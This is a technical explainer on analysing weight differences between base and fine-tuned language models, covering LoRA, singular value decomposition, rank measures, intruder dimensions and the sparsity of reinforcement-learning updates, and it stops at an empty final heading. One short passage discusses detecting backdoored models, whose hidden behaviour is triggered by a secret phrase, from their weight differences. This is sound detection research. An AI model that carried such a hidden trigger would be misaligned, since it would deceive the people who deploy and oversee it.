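# Interpreting weight differences and low-rank structure in fine-tuned models

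## What a weight difference is

Fine-tuning is further training of a language model, usually on far less text than the original training used, to change how the model behaves. Developers fine-tune a model that only continues text into an assistant that answers questions, and other people then fine-tune the assistant for medicine or code, or to remove its refusals. Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters (its weights), the millions or billions of numbers, mostly in matrices, that determine what the model computes. The matrices keep their shapes, so anyone who has both versions can subtract the old weights from the new ones to get the weight difference, written ΔW.

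The base model is the model before the fine-tuning under study. It may already have been fine-tuned. The open model OLMo 2 1B, for example, went through three stages of training after pretraining. In *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, Altaf (2026) treats the model at the end of each stage as the base for the next.

Subtraction is appealing largely because it needs no training data, which developers often keep private even when they publish a model's weights. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) counted more than 3,000 fine-tuned versions of one model, Llama-2 7B, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July 2025.

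### Linear layers and the residual stream

A transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Linear layers then do most of the computation. A linear layer takes a vector x and returns Wx, where W is a matrix. Each number in the output is a weighted sum of the numbers in x, and the weights are one row of W. Some authors write the vector as a row before the matrix, which swaps left and right in everything that follows.

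The model keeps one running vector for each token between layers, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) describes it as the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. The stream does no processing itself. A layer reads from it by multiplying it by a matrix and writes to it by adding a vector.

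Each block of a transformer has two parts, attention and an MLP, or feed-forward network. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the full equations for both. In attention, the query and key matrices determine how much each earlier token counts for the current one, the value matrix extracts a vector from each of those tokens, and the output projection turns the weighted sum of these vectors into one that the model can add to the stream. The MLP expands the stream into a longer vector of "neurons", applies a non-linear function to each neuron separately, and shrinks the result back to the width of the stream with a matrix called the down-projection.

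Many current models have seven such matrices per block: query, key, value and output in the attention part, and gate, up and down in the MLP. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model that Altaf studies, has 168 across its 24 blocks. Only two in each block, the attention output projection and the MLP down-projection, write to the residual stream; the other five read from it. Zhong and Raghunathan take their directions from the two that write to it, because changing their output changes the vector that all later layers receive.

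### The identity, and where it stops

Let W be a matrix in the base model and W′ the same matrix after fine-tuning. Give both the same input x. Then

W′x − Wx = (W′ − W)x = ΔW x.

This is the distributive law, so it holds exactly for every x, including inputs unlike anything in the training data. For that one layer, ΔW fully describes what training changed.

For the network as a whole the identity fails. Consider a layer in the tenth block. In the fine-tuned model the nine blocks before it have changed as well, so it no longer receives x but some other vector, x + δ. Its output then differs from the base layer's output by

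W′(x + δ) − Wx = ΔW x + W′δ.

The term ΔW x is the change due to the layer's own weights. The term W′δ is the change that comes from earlier blocks, passed through the layer's new weights. Even a layer whose weights did not change in training (ΔW = 0) will give a different output if δ is not zero. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states the general proposition that the residual stream after any block is the initial vector plus every preceding update, and that every component reads from this stream. Changing one matrix near the start of the network therefore changes the inputs to nearly everything after it.

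Transformers are not linear from end to end, so we cannot multiply their matrices together to obtain a single exact difference for the whole model. Normalisation rescales the stream before each part of a block by a factor that depends on the stream itself, attention weights pass through a softmax (a function that turns scores into proportions), and the MLP applies a non-linear function to each neuron. How these steps change δ therefore depends on x. The problem arises even inside one MLP, because a fine-tune that alters the up-projection also alters the neuron activations that the down-projection receives. When two models generate text, they also process different text after the first token on which they disagree.

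### What produces a weight difference

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer supplies prompts x and example responses y, and training adjusts the parameters to make those responses more probable. The objective is to maximise the log-probability of each response token given the prompt and the response tokens before it, log P(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎), summed over all tokens and examples.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own responses instead of learning from example responses. A reward function scores them. This might be a program that checks the answer to a mathematics problem, or a second model that predicts human ratings. Training then makes high-scoring responses more likely, to maximise the average reward over the model's own responses. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of responses with one marked as better. It falls between RL and training on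 example responses, and some studies count it as RL. All of these methods produce a ΔW of the same form.

Full fine-tuning may move every entry of every matrix. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced a much more restricted kind, low-rank adaptation, which freezes W and trains two thin matrices beside it. If W has d rows and k columns, A has r rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and r is small. The layer computes

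h = Wx + (α/r) BAx.

A compresses x to r numbers, and B expands those numbers into an output vector. The constant α sets the scale of the adapter, and dividing by r reduces the need to retune the other settings when r changes. B starts at zero, so the adapter does nothing at the first step. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions its outputs can take, and BA has rank at most r. A GPT-3 matrix with 12,288 rows and columns has about 151 million entries, while a rank-four adapter for it has 98,304. After training, one can add the scaled product to W and delete the adapter. Subtracting the base weights from the merged weights recovers the scaled product.

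When r = 1, A is a single input vector a and B is a single output vector b. Ignoring scale, the adapter adds b multiplied by a·x, which measures how much of a is present in the input x.

### Singular directions and steering vectors

Full fine-tuning yields no ready-made a and b. The singular value decomposition (SVD) supplies their equivalent for any matrix, by writing it as a sum of rank-one terms:

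ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

The v's are input directions, all of length one and perpendicular to one another. The u's are output directions with the same properties. The singular values σ are strengths, in descending order. Applied to an input, the sum becomes

ΔW x = σ₁(v₁·x)u₁ + σ₂(v₂·x)u₂ + …

so each term behaves like a rank-one adapter. If σ₁ is 3 and x extends 2 units along v₁, the first term adds 6 units of u₁; if x is perpendicular to v₁, it adds nothing. For the two matrices that write to the residual stream, the u's are directions in the stream. Cutting the sum off after k terms gives the closest matrix of rank k to ΔW, measured by squared error, and that is the usual reason for examining the first few terms and ignoring the rest. One caution: the mathematics forces the directions to be perpendicular, and training does not. A single learned behaviour may spread over several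 singular directions, and a single direction may mix several behaviours.

A steering vector changes a model's behaviour without changing its weights. While the model runs, the experimenter adds the same vector v to the residual stream at some layer, whatever the input. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) gives a typical recipe, h + αv/‖v‖, where α is a chosen multiple of the average length of a set of the model's activations, so that the effect is neither negligible nor overwhelming. A rank-one term of ΔW also adds a vector in a fixed direction, but scales it by v₁·x, which depends on the input. When v₁·x hardly varies from token to token, the term acts nearly like a steering vector.

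### Comparing activations instead

Activation comparison studies δ from the derivation above, the difference between the vectors (activations) that the two models compute at a given layer and token when run on the same text. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Julian Minder and colleagues average this difference over 10,000 samples of ordinary text, separately for each of the first five tokens, at the model's middle layer. They then translate the average into vocabulary tokens or add it back as a steering vector. In models fine-tuned on one narrow subject, that subject shows up even though the text is unrelated to it. Other researchers first pass the activations through a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to express each activation a as Σ fᵢvᵢ, a weighted sum of a few directions from a dictionary of many thousands. This can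 reveal changes that are hard to see in the raw vectors. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), activations before and after SFT kept a cosine similarity above 0.96 (1 means the same direction), while the similarity between their autoencoder coefficients fell as low as 0.557. The experiment used a ready-made dictionary, so part of that drop may reflect a poorer fit to the fine-tuned model. An autoencoder will also lack a dedicated direction for any behaviour absent from its training data.

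Two models can also be compared by their outputs alone. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the scores they give to each possible next token. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) applies one common test to comparisons of weights, activations and outputs, and finds that each kind can miss differences that another detects.

### Why researchers expected simple differences

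The hope of interpreting ΔW goes back to a few results from 2020 and 2021. In *How fine can fine-tuning be?*, Radiya-Dixit and Wang (2020) found that the weights of BERT, a language model with 109 million parameters, barely change during fine-tuning on a standard set of language-understanding tasks. The angular distance between the old and new attention matrices was between 0.001 and 0.027. On this scale, 0.027 is about five degrees, and unrelated random matrices are at 0.5, a right angle. The value and output projections changed considerably more than the query and key projections. On one paraphrase task, excluding 40% of the parameters from training lowered the F1 score by less than a point, from 89.4 to 88.7. But a small change isn't necessarily simple, since a matrix that differs very slightly in every entry can still differ in every direction.

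Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, came closer to measuring how simple fine-tuning can be. They trained only a vector z of d numbers, which a fixed random projection P maps to a change in all the model's parameters: θ = θ₀ + P(z). The intrinsic dimension of a task, a concept from Li and colleagues (2018), is the smallest d that reaches 90% of the score of full fine-tuning. If full fine-tuning gives 85% accuracy, the threshold is 76.5%. For RoBERTa-Large, they estimated an intrinsic dimension of 207 on a paraphrase task with some 3,700 training examples and 774 on a question-matching task with 363,000. For the smaller BERT-Base, the estimates were 1,608 and 8,030. Intrinsic dimension was generally lower for larger models and for models with more pretraining.

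This result shows that a simple solution exists, but leaves open whether ordinary training finds it. The update has only 207 free numbers, but the random projection spreads them over whole matrices, so the resulting ΔW will generally have full rank rather than low rank.

Hu and colleagues, who introduced LoRA, were inspired by intrinsic dimension and hypothesised that ΔW has a low "intrinsic rank". On GPT-3, rank-one adapters on the query and value matrices reached 73.4% accuracy at turning questions into database queries, compared with 73.5% for rank 64 and 73.8% for full fine-tuning. With adapters on the query matrix alone, rank one did somewhat worse than rank 64 (68.8% against 70.0%). When they compared adapters of rank 8 and rank 64 trained on the same model, the strongest direction overlapped substantially and the others did not, so they suspected that the other directions were mostly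 noise. They did not expect such a small rank to be enough for every task, and gave the example of a task in a different language from the one used in pretraining.

A low-rank adapter that works shows that a low-rank change is enough for the task, but it is little evidence of what change unrestricted training makes. The expectation that this change is also low-rank has held up only in part. When Altaf fine-tuned all the parameters of Qwen2.5-0.5B on 10,000 instruction examples, the updates had a few strong directions and a very long tail of weak ones. On average, 97% of an update's singular values exceeded a hundredth of the largest, close to the 99.6% for pure noise, but the top direction accounted for 4.2% of the sum of squared singular values, compared with 0.6% for noise.

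A practitioner interpreting a weight difference ΔW needs to measure how large and how concentrated it is, using measures such as stable rank, and compare the results with a baseline. If a few directions stand out, the next questions are what behaviour they correspond to and whether they cause it or merely accompany it. In a model with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a secret phrase in the prompt, one would hope to find words for that behaviour among the output directions and the phrase itself among the input directions. Petrowitsch and colleagues found backdoored models whose input-side differences pointed to the secret phrase, but those of control models trained on the same prompts with harmless answers pointed to it just as strongly. Testing whether a direction causes the behaviour requires removing it, or adding it alone to the base model, and observing what the model then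 does.

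## Computing the difference and measuring its rank

### From two checkpoints to one difference

The first step is to identify the exact base checkpoint, the saved copy of the parameters from which the fine-tuning started. Many open models come in a pretrained and an instruction-tuned version with identical shapes, so subtracting the wrong one raises no error, but the result also includes the instruction tuning. The configuration file of a LoRA adapter usually names its base. For a complete set of fine-tuned weights, an analyst can subtract each candidate in turn. The right one normally gives the smallest difference, and any tensor (stored array of parameters) that the developer froze will differ by exactly zero.

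Next, the analyst pairs the tensors by name and shape. Some may not correspond directly, because some file formats join the query, key and value matrices into one array or store a matrix transposed, and a fine-tune that adds tokens to the vocabulary has extra embedding rows with no counterpart in the base. The analyst should convert both copies to float32, a 32-bit format, before subtracting, since developers mostly publish weights in 16-bit formats such as bfloat16. The conversion loses nothing and avoids further 16-bit rounding in later steps, but it cannot restore small changes that rounding erased when the developer saved the model.

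For a LoRA adapter, ΔW is BA times its scale, which is not always the standard α/r. Xie and Alanwar (2026) point out in *The Intruder Threshold* that the rsLoRA variant uses α/√r. With r = 64 and α = 128, the standard scale is 2 and the rsLoRA scale is 16. Using the wrong scale multiplies every singular value of a matrix by the same factor, so it doesn't change the directions or the rank measures, but it invalidates any comparison of size with the base weights or another adapter.

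For some adapter types, the weight difference ΔW is not BA. *SORSA* (Cao and Song, 2024) gives the formulas for two of them, DoRA and PiSSA. DoRA rescales each column of W + BA to a learned length, which changes the whole matrix and generally gives ΔW full rank. PiSSA initializes BA to the top r terms of the base matrix's SVD and freezes the remainder. Its ΔW is the trained BA minus the initial BA, which has rank at most 2r. An analyst who treated the trained BA as the update would mostly be analyzing the base model. Merging an unfamiliar adapter into the weights and then subtracting the original base weights is a safe way to compute ΔW.

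A full SVD of a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns is slow, and for a LoRA product it is unnecessary. QR factorisation writes a tall matrix as a matrix Q, whose columns are perpendicular and of length one, times a small square matrix R. Let B = Q₁R₁ and Aᵀ = Q₂R₂. Then

BA = Q₁(R₁R₂ᵀ)Q₂ᵀ.

The matrix in brackets is only r × r. If its SVD is USVᵀ, the exact SVD of BA has the singular values in S, with the columns of Q₁U as output directions and the columns of Q₂V as input directions. Xie and Alanwar use a related reduction to track the SVD of W + BA as they vary an adapter's strength across 25 settings.

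### Why the factors mean little on their own

It is tempting to skip the SVD and read the columns of B directly, but training does not determine them uniquely. For any invertible r × r matrix G,

(BG)(G⁻¹A) = BA.

A rank-two adapter with output vectors b₁ and b₂ and input vectors a₁ and a₂ has the product b₁a₁ᵀ + b₂a₂ᵀ. Replacing b₂ with b₁ + b₂ and a₁ with a₁ − a₂ gives b₁(a₁ − a₂)ᵀ + (b₁ + b₂)a₂ᵀ, which expands to the same product. The model behaves identically, even though one output vector and one input vector have changed. Two training runs could therefore reach the same ΔW with factors that look unrelated, so interpretation should focus on the product rather than the factors.

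Rank one is the exception because G is then a single number, which can only stretch one of b and a while shrinking the other, or flip the sign of both. The SVD is less ambiguous, but each pair u, v can still change sign together, and when two singular values are nearly equal, the individual directions are arbitrary within the plane they span.

### Hidden units in a different order

Subtraction also assumes that entry (i, j) has the same role in both models. Two neurons in an MLP can be swapped by exchanging two rows of the up and gate projections and the matching two columns of the down-projection. This does not change what the MLP computes, but it produces a large weight difference that reflects no change in function.

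When two matrices are applied in sequence with nothing non-linear between them, like the value and output projections of an attention head, any rotation R can change both matrices without changing their product, because W₂W₁ = (W₂R⁻¹)(RW₁). In the unfinished draft *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (August 2025), Jin, Lv and colleagues illustrate this with a pair of small matrices. They rotate the pair by ten degrees, estimate the rotation from the weights with a standard formula (the Procrustes solution, itself an SVD) and undo it, after which the difference should vanish apart from rounding. They extend the argument to the MLP, where the non-linear function breaks it. They also argue that training favors such rotations, which seems doubtful because a rotation that leaves the function unchanged also leaves the loss unchanged, so the gradient has no component along it.

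Ordinary fine-tuning normally keeps the base model's coordinates. They can stop matching after file conversion (the original Llama release and the Hugging Face version order the rows of the query and key matrices differently) or when the models being compared were trained separately. If a reordering pairs each row with an unrelated one of similar length, the norm of ΔW (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is about √2, or 1.4, times the norm of W. The largest angle that Radiya-Dixit and Wang measured in BERT, about five degrees, corresponds to a ratio of only about 0.08. A ratio near 1.4 is therefore a reason to check the base checkpoint and the row order before any further analysis.

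### Measures of rank

Because of rounding and noise, almost no singular value is exactly zero, so analysts count the values above a cut-off. This count, called the numerical rank, depends heavily on the cut-off. A merged rank-16 adapter can have full numerical rank because of rounding alone, even though its first 16 singular directions hold nearly all of the update.

Stable rank needs no cut-off. It is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value:

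(σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …) / σ₁².

Cumulative energy is the share of that same sum found in the first k directions. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, use a third measure, effective rank. It scales the singular values to proportions pᵢ that add up to one and takes the exponential of their entropy, exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ). Xie and Alanwar use the participation ratio, usually defined as (Σσᵢ²)² / Σσᵢ⁴. All of these give n for a matrix with n nonzero singular values, all equal. They generally give different values for other spectra, as two invented examples show.

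| Measure | Values 4, 1, 1, 1 | One value of 10, a thousand of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | 4 | 1,001 |
| Stable rank | 1.19 | 3.5 |
| Participation ratio | 1.4 | 12 |
| Effective rank | 3.2 | 962 |
| Energy in the first direction | 84% | 29% |
| Directions needed for 90% of the energy | 3 | 861 |

In the left-hand column, the squared singular values are 16, 1, 1 and 1, which add up to 19. The stable rank is 19/16, and the first direction has 16/19 of the energy. In the right-hand column, the large value adds 100 to the sum of squares and the thousand small ones together add 250, so the stable rank is 350/100, or 3.5.

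Stable rank is the reciprocal of the first direction's share of the energy, so it does not measure how the rest is spread. A stable rank of 3.5 does not mean that three or four directions are enough. The first four directions of the right-hand spectrum hold 29% of the energy, whereas a matrix with four equal singular values has a similar stable rank, 4, and all its energy in four directions. Stable rank is best reported together with the cumulative energy at several values of k. Energy is also not the same as influence on behaviour, because a weak direction closely aligned with the model's actual inputs can matter more than a strong one nearly orthogonal to them.

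### What supervised fine-tuning does to the spectrum

Full fine-tuning spreads its update across many directions. Shuttleworth and colleagues found effective ranks consistently above 400 in RoBERTa-base, a model with a width of 768, after fine-tuning it to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Xie and Alanwar report participation ratios of roughly 385 for Qwen2.5-7B and 345 for Llama-3.1-8B. The two measures are not interchangeable, but neither result indicates a low-rank matrix, and both are consistent with the long tail of weak directions that Altaf found in a smaller Qwen model. Theoretical work on LoRA often assumes a low-rank update instead. Zhang, Liu and Chen (2025) prove in *One-step full gradient suffices for low-rank fine-tuning, provably and efficiently* that a modified LoRA can recover the ideal weight change, but they assume, among other things, that this change has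 low rank.

Several studies decompose the old and new weight matrices separately, rather than ΔW, to test whether training changed the singular values or rotated the singular vectors. Their results conflict. In *Weight Spectra Induced Efficient Model Adaptation*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2025) fully fine-tuned LLaMA3-8B on Commonsense170K, a collection of commonsense reasoning questions. In randomly chosen layers, the largest singular values grew and the rest hardly changed. The top singular vectors were nearly perpendicular to the original ones, while the lower ones stayed close to the originals. But Si and colleagues compared only vectors with the same position in the ranking. If the second and third vectors swap places, this comparison counts both as new, even though both directions are still present.

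Jin and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-11B and Qwen-2.5-7B on a card game, first with SFT and then with RL, and tested them on the game with altered card values. Llama's accuracy on the altered game peaked at 17.5% early in SFT, fell to 9.0% by the end of SFT, and recovered to 15.4% after RL. In the August 2025 draft, the singular values barely changed, by at most 0.005 in the first attention layer. They report that the leading singular vectors turned by 25 to 30 degrees and those in the tail by nearly 90, in almost the same way for SFT and RL.

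These angles need checking before anyone relies on them. The draft uses principal angles, which compare two whole subspaces and don't correspond to particular singular vectors. They are sorted from smallest to largest, so the rise towards 90 degrees is built into the measure. Also, if the smallest angle between the complete column spaces of two matrices is 25 degrees, the norm of their difference must be at least 42% of the norm of the new matrix (sin 25° ≈ 0.42). That would be a surprisingly large change for SFT with a learning rate of 1e-6.

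In the lead author's fuller paper, *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) put the singular values from an earlier checkpoint back into the fine-tuned matrices and found almost no effect. Putting back the singular vectors changed performance considerably, and they conclude that rotation matters more than the singular values do. A simpler reading is that almost any diffuse update will look like pure rotation. To first order, the change in a singular value σᵢ is uᵢᵀΔWvᵢ, so if we write ΔW in the coordinates of W's singular vectors, only the diagonal entries change the singular values, and the rest turn the vectors. In a random 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, the diagonal holds about 1/4,096 of the energy. Restoring the vectors would then have a large effect because it amounts to removing nearly all of ΔW, while restoring the values removes almost none of it.

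Restoring only the top 768 vectors recovered some of the lost accuracy on the altered game in Llama but had little effect in Qwen. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers further support for the importance of the top directions. Its method penalises rotation of these directions during SFT on mathematics, and improves the balance between the trained task and other tasks in Llama and Qwen models of 3 to 8 billion parameters.

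### Intruder dimensions

Shuttleworth and colleagues avoid the problem of position by comparing each new singular vector with every old one. They call a singular vector y of the fine-tuned matrix an intruder dimension if its cosine similarity with all the singular vectors xᵢ of the base matrix is below a threshold ε:

maxᵢ |cos(y, xᵢ)| < ε.

*Beyond LoRA* (2026) writes out the absolute value, which is necessary because the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary. The procedure takes the SVD of both matrices, tests the ten singular vectors of the new matrix with the largest singular values, and counts the intruders across all matrices in the model. In high dimensions, a vector can be far from every original singular vector even though the original vectors span the whole space. The largest absolute cosine must be at least 1/√n in n dimensions, which is 0.71 for n = 2 but only 0.016 for n = 4,096.

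LoRA produced intruders in LLaMA2-7B at ranks up to at least 256, and in RoBERTa at ranks up to 16. Full fine-tuning almost never produced any among the ten strongest vectors, even with ε between 0.6 and 0.9. A rank-2,048 adapter trained on mathematics had none and resembled full fine-tuning. In models trained on code, however, the difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning largely disappeared beyond the top ten vectors, which the researchers attribute to how much code differs from ordinary text.

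More intruders also tend to accompany more forgetting, which the study measures mainly as a rise in loss on text similar to the pretraining data. The rank correlation between the number of intruders and forgetting was 0.97 across learning rates and stages of training in RoBERTa, and 0.59 in LLaMA2-7B. To test causation, Shuttleworth and colleagues multiplied the strongest intruder in each matrix by a factor λ and left everything else unchanged. With λ = 0.3 in a rank-256 mathematics adapter for LLaMA2-7B, forgetting fell by 33% and test accuracy by 0.1%. Weakening a neighbouring pretrained direction instead of the intruder made forgetting worse.

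The loss of accuracy is sometimes larger. At rank 16, the same λ reduced forgetting by 47% and accuracy by 15%. In a rank-one RoBERTa adapter, λ = 0.1 reduced forgetting by 13% and accuracy by 19%, so the intruder evidently contained much of what that adapter had learned. Despite its intruders, LoRA mostly forgot less than full fine-tuning, except at high learning rates or when the researchers trained one model on six tasks in succession.

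Later work has refined the idea. *VeFA* (2025) reports that a layer with a moderate number of intruders may carry a large share of the update's energy in them, or the reverse, which makes the bare count a poor summary. Xie and Alanwar ask how strong an update must be before an intruder appears. Shuttleworth and colleagues had noted that adding a random direction stronger than W's largest singular value should create one. Xie and Alanwar derive a lower threshold from the whole spectrum. For a square matrix with p singular values it is 1/φ(z), where

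φ(z) = (1/p) Σ z/(z² − σᵢ²)

and z lies just above σ₁. An intruder should appear when the largest singular value of the scaled product BA passes this threshold.

Across 18 adapters, the formula's prediction was within a factor of two of the measured threshold in 82% of layers. This is weak evidence for the formula, since assigning every layer its adapter's median threshold does equally well (83%), and the choice of z alone typically changes the prediction by a factor of 2.2 to 2.4 in the main models. The formula was more convincing at separating layers with intruders from layers without them at the adapter's normal strength, with an average AUC of 0.89 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). It also explains why full fine-tuning doesn't produce intruders. Those updates were spread over so many directions that the strongest new one reached only 0.5% of the threshold in Qwen and 0.8% in Llama.

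Under the same training recipe, the proportion of layers with intruders in rank-256 adapters ranged from zero in OLMo-2 to 91% in Mistral-7B. When Xie and Alanwar halved Mistral's learning rate, the proportion fell to 27%. An intruder is therefore a sign of a strong, concentrated update to a particular base model, and one can infer very little from it about what the developer taught the model. Anyone who has both checkpoints can find the new direction more simply from the SVD of ΔW.

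### Controls

Three comparisons help to interpret these numbers. The easiest to compute is with a random matrix of the same shape and norm. A square Gaussian matrix with n rows has a stable rank of about n/4, so for n = 4,096 the baseline is roughly 1,000, and an update with a stable rank of 100 is fairly concentrated. For a LoRA adapter, the random matrix must also have rank r, or the adapter will look unusually concentrated merely because its rank is limited. A stricter version keeps the singular values of ΔW but randomises its directions, to test whether the directions matter as well as the concentration. Xie and Alanwar ran a test of this kind with synthetic updates of equal norm. Updates concentrated in one random direction created intruders in every matrix they tried, while equally concentrated updates along the base matrix's own top directions created none.

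A second training run with a different random seed shows which findings are stable. Shuttleworth and colleagues found nearly the same number of intruders across five seeds, and in Xie and Alanwar's repeat runs the ranking of layers by threshold correlated at 0.88 to 0.93. These summary figures can repeat even when the directions themselves do not, so an analyst who intends to interpret a direction should compare it across seeds, using the products and not the factors. Two unrelated directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in absolute value, so even a cosine of 0.3 is far above chance.

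The most demanding control is a harmless fine-tune of the same base, with the same method, rank, learning rate, number of steps and, where possible, the same prompts. It requires another training run and some idea of how the developer trained the suspect model, but only this control separates the effects of learning a particular behaviour from those of fine-tuning in general. Xie and Alanwar found that adapters trained on four different tasks from one base had overlapping intruder thresholds, so the shape of a spectrum may hardly distinguish a harmful fine-tune from a harmless one.

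## Counting which parameters reinforcement learning changes

The rank measures describe how a weight difference spreads over directions. Update sparsity is the fraction of its individual entries that are zero, meaning that training left those stored parameters unchanged. The term describes only the difference, since a sparse update to a dense model still gives a dense model. Full fine-tuning with SFT changes nearly every parameter, while RL often leaves most of the stored values exactly unchanged.

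### Sparse updates of nearly full rank

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, found that RL left most parameters unchanged in published checkpoints. They count seven methods as RL. PPO, GRPO and PRIME train on responses that the model generates during training, while DPO, KTO, ORPO and SimPO learn from a fixed collection of rated responses. In ten models trained with these methods, between 68.5% and 96.0% of the parameters stayed the same, compared with 6% to 15% in three SFT models. Even after more than 8,000 RL steps, with no SFT beforehand, 86.0% of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's parameters were unchanged.

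Nearly every matrix had a similar proportion of changed entries, except in the normalisation layers, which hardly changed. The update matrices were also close to full rank, with an average numerical rank of 99.2% to 99.8% of the maximum in four models. By contrast, a LoRA adapter's product BA usually changes every entry of a matrix but has very low rank.

Mukherjee and colleagues then tested whether training only the changed parameters is enough. They took a finished run, made a mask with a 1 for each parameter that had changed and a 0 for the rest, and trained again from the same starting point on the same data. At each step they multiplied the gradient by the mask, so only the previously changed parameters could move. The new models shared 94.0% of their weights with the full run for DPO and 90.5% for PRIME. They also scored slightly higher, averaging 41.9 against 40.3 on the DPO tests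 and getting 72.2 against 69.8 on the 500 mathematics problems used for PRIME. The PRIME gap is about 12 problems, which is within ordinary sampling error.

The percentages of matching weights overstate the agreement between the two runs, because every weight outside the mask matches by construction. Neither run changed those weights' stored values. If the masks excluded the same share of weights as stayed unchanged in the published models (81.4% for DPO and 77.0% for PRIME), then about 68% and 59% of the trainable weights matched. The two models matched completely when the tolerance was ten times looser, but the study doesn't report what share of base-model weights would also match at that tolerance, which is needed to interpret the result. The study also didn't train a random subset of weights of the same size for comparison.

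Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the sparsity to the training data. They argue that a model needs little change if it already gives high probability to the responses it trains on. SFT on correct answers that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had itself generated left 91.2% of the parameters unchanged, and a repeated version of this procedure left 69.4% unchanged. DPO on data unlike the model's own outputs left about 7% unchanged. These comparisons rely partly on published models, which may also differ in learning rate and number of training steps.

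### What bfloat16 can store

A change has to be large enough for the number format to record it. Most of these models use bfloat16, which keeps seven binary digits after the leading one. That gives 128 evenly spaced values between each power of two and the next. Between 0.0156 and 0.0313 the spacing is 0.0156/128, or about 0.00012. A weight near 0.02 that moves by less than half of this, about 0.00006, rounds back to its old value.

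Training software commonly keeps a second copy of the weights in float32, which has much finer spacing, and rounds it to bfloat16 to run the model. Small changes can therefore add up in the float32 copy before the bfloat16 value changes. RL runs often use a learning rate of about 0.000001, and Adam, the usual optimiser, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at each update, regardless of the gradient's size. At that rate, a weight near 0.02 needs about 60 updates in the same direction before its bfloat16 value changes, or typically some 3,700 if the direction varies at random. A single update is enough only for weights smaller than about 0.0005. With a learning rate ten times higher, a weight near 0.02 would need about six updates in the same direction.

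The same arithmetic probably explains the result for the normalisation layers. Their parameters are usually much larger than matrix entries, and at 0.5 adjacent stored values are 0.0039 apart. A parameter of that size would have to move by about 0.002 before its stored value changed, which would take about 2,000 updates in the same direction.

A second problem is that Mukherjee and colleagues treated two stored values as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. For weights with magnitudes below about 0.002, one bfloat16 step is smaller than that, so a real change of one step counts as no change. Their appendix repeats the count with tighter tolerances for 12 models. At 0.00000001, close to a test for exact equality, the Eurus model trained with KTO falls from 96.0% unchanged to 71.8%, and a Mistral model trained with PPO falls from 80.8% to 52.5%. DeepSeek Math's figure barely changes,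 from 68.5% to 68.1%. The four largest falls, of 24 to 30 percentage points, are all in descendants of Mistral-7B, perhaps because that model has unusually many very small weights. The appendix also includes a model trained with ORPO that had 53.2% unchanged at the original tolerance, below the minimum of 68.5% given in the main text. At the strictest tolerance, the 12 models range from 50% to 88% unchanged. RL updates are still much sparser than SFT updates, but the most striking figures depend on the tolerance.

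### A relative test and a three-part theory

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, replaced the fixed tolerance with a relative one. They count a weight as unchanged if

|new − old| ≤ 0.001 × max(|new|, |old|).

Two different bfloat16 values always differ by more than 0.39% of the larger one, so the test counts a parameter as unchanged only if its values before and after training are identical. By this test, RL left 36% to 92% of the parameters unchanged and SFT left 0.6% to 18.8%. The lowest RL figures, 38.4% and 36.3%, came from two versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained for an unusually long time on a mixture of tasks.

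Zhu and colleagues dispute the claim that the unchanged parameters play no part in training. They propose that RL makes small changes nearly everywhere, that the pretrained model's structure determines where the larger changes occur, and that rounding removes the rest. Their theory has three parts, which they call gates.

The first is a limit on how far one update can move the model's output probabilities. KL divergence measures the gap between two probability distributions and is zero when they are identical. For a small parameter change Δ, the divergence between the new model and the old one is approximately

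½ ΔᵀFΔ,

where F, the Fisher information matrix, describes how strongly the output probabilities respond to a change in each direction. If the divergence is at most K, and F is at least μ in every direction that the update uses, then the length of Δ is at most about √(2K/μ). Some RL algorithms subtract a KL penalty from the reward. Zhu and colleagues argue that the others have an implicit limit, because they clip the ratio between a token's new and old probabilities to a narrow range around one.

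The second gate concerns where a small update goes. Let γ be the gap between the kth and the next singular value of the old matrix. A standard theorem by Wedin then bounds how far the space of its top k directions can turn:

sin(angle) ≤ ‖ΔW‖/γ,

where ‖ΔW‖ is the largest singular value of the update. No singular value can change by more than ‖ΔW‖ either. Zhu and colleagues infer that RL preserves the strong directions of a pretrained matrix and makes its changes elsewhere, in directions where the model's behaviour is less sensitive.

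Precision is the third gate, because a stored weight changes only if its update exceeds about half the gap between representable values near that weight. Many small updates therefore don't change the saved file.

These theorems apply to any small update, including one from SFT with a low learning rate. They bound each step separately, so thousands of small steps can still add up to a large change. The evidence that RL avoids the strong directions is experimental. The theorems do not prove it, since a small update could lie entirely along those directions and still satisfy both bounds.

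### Overlap between runs

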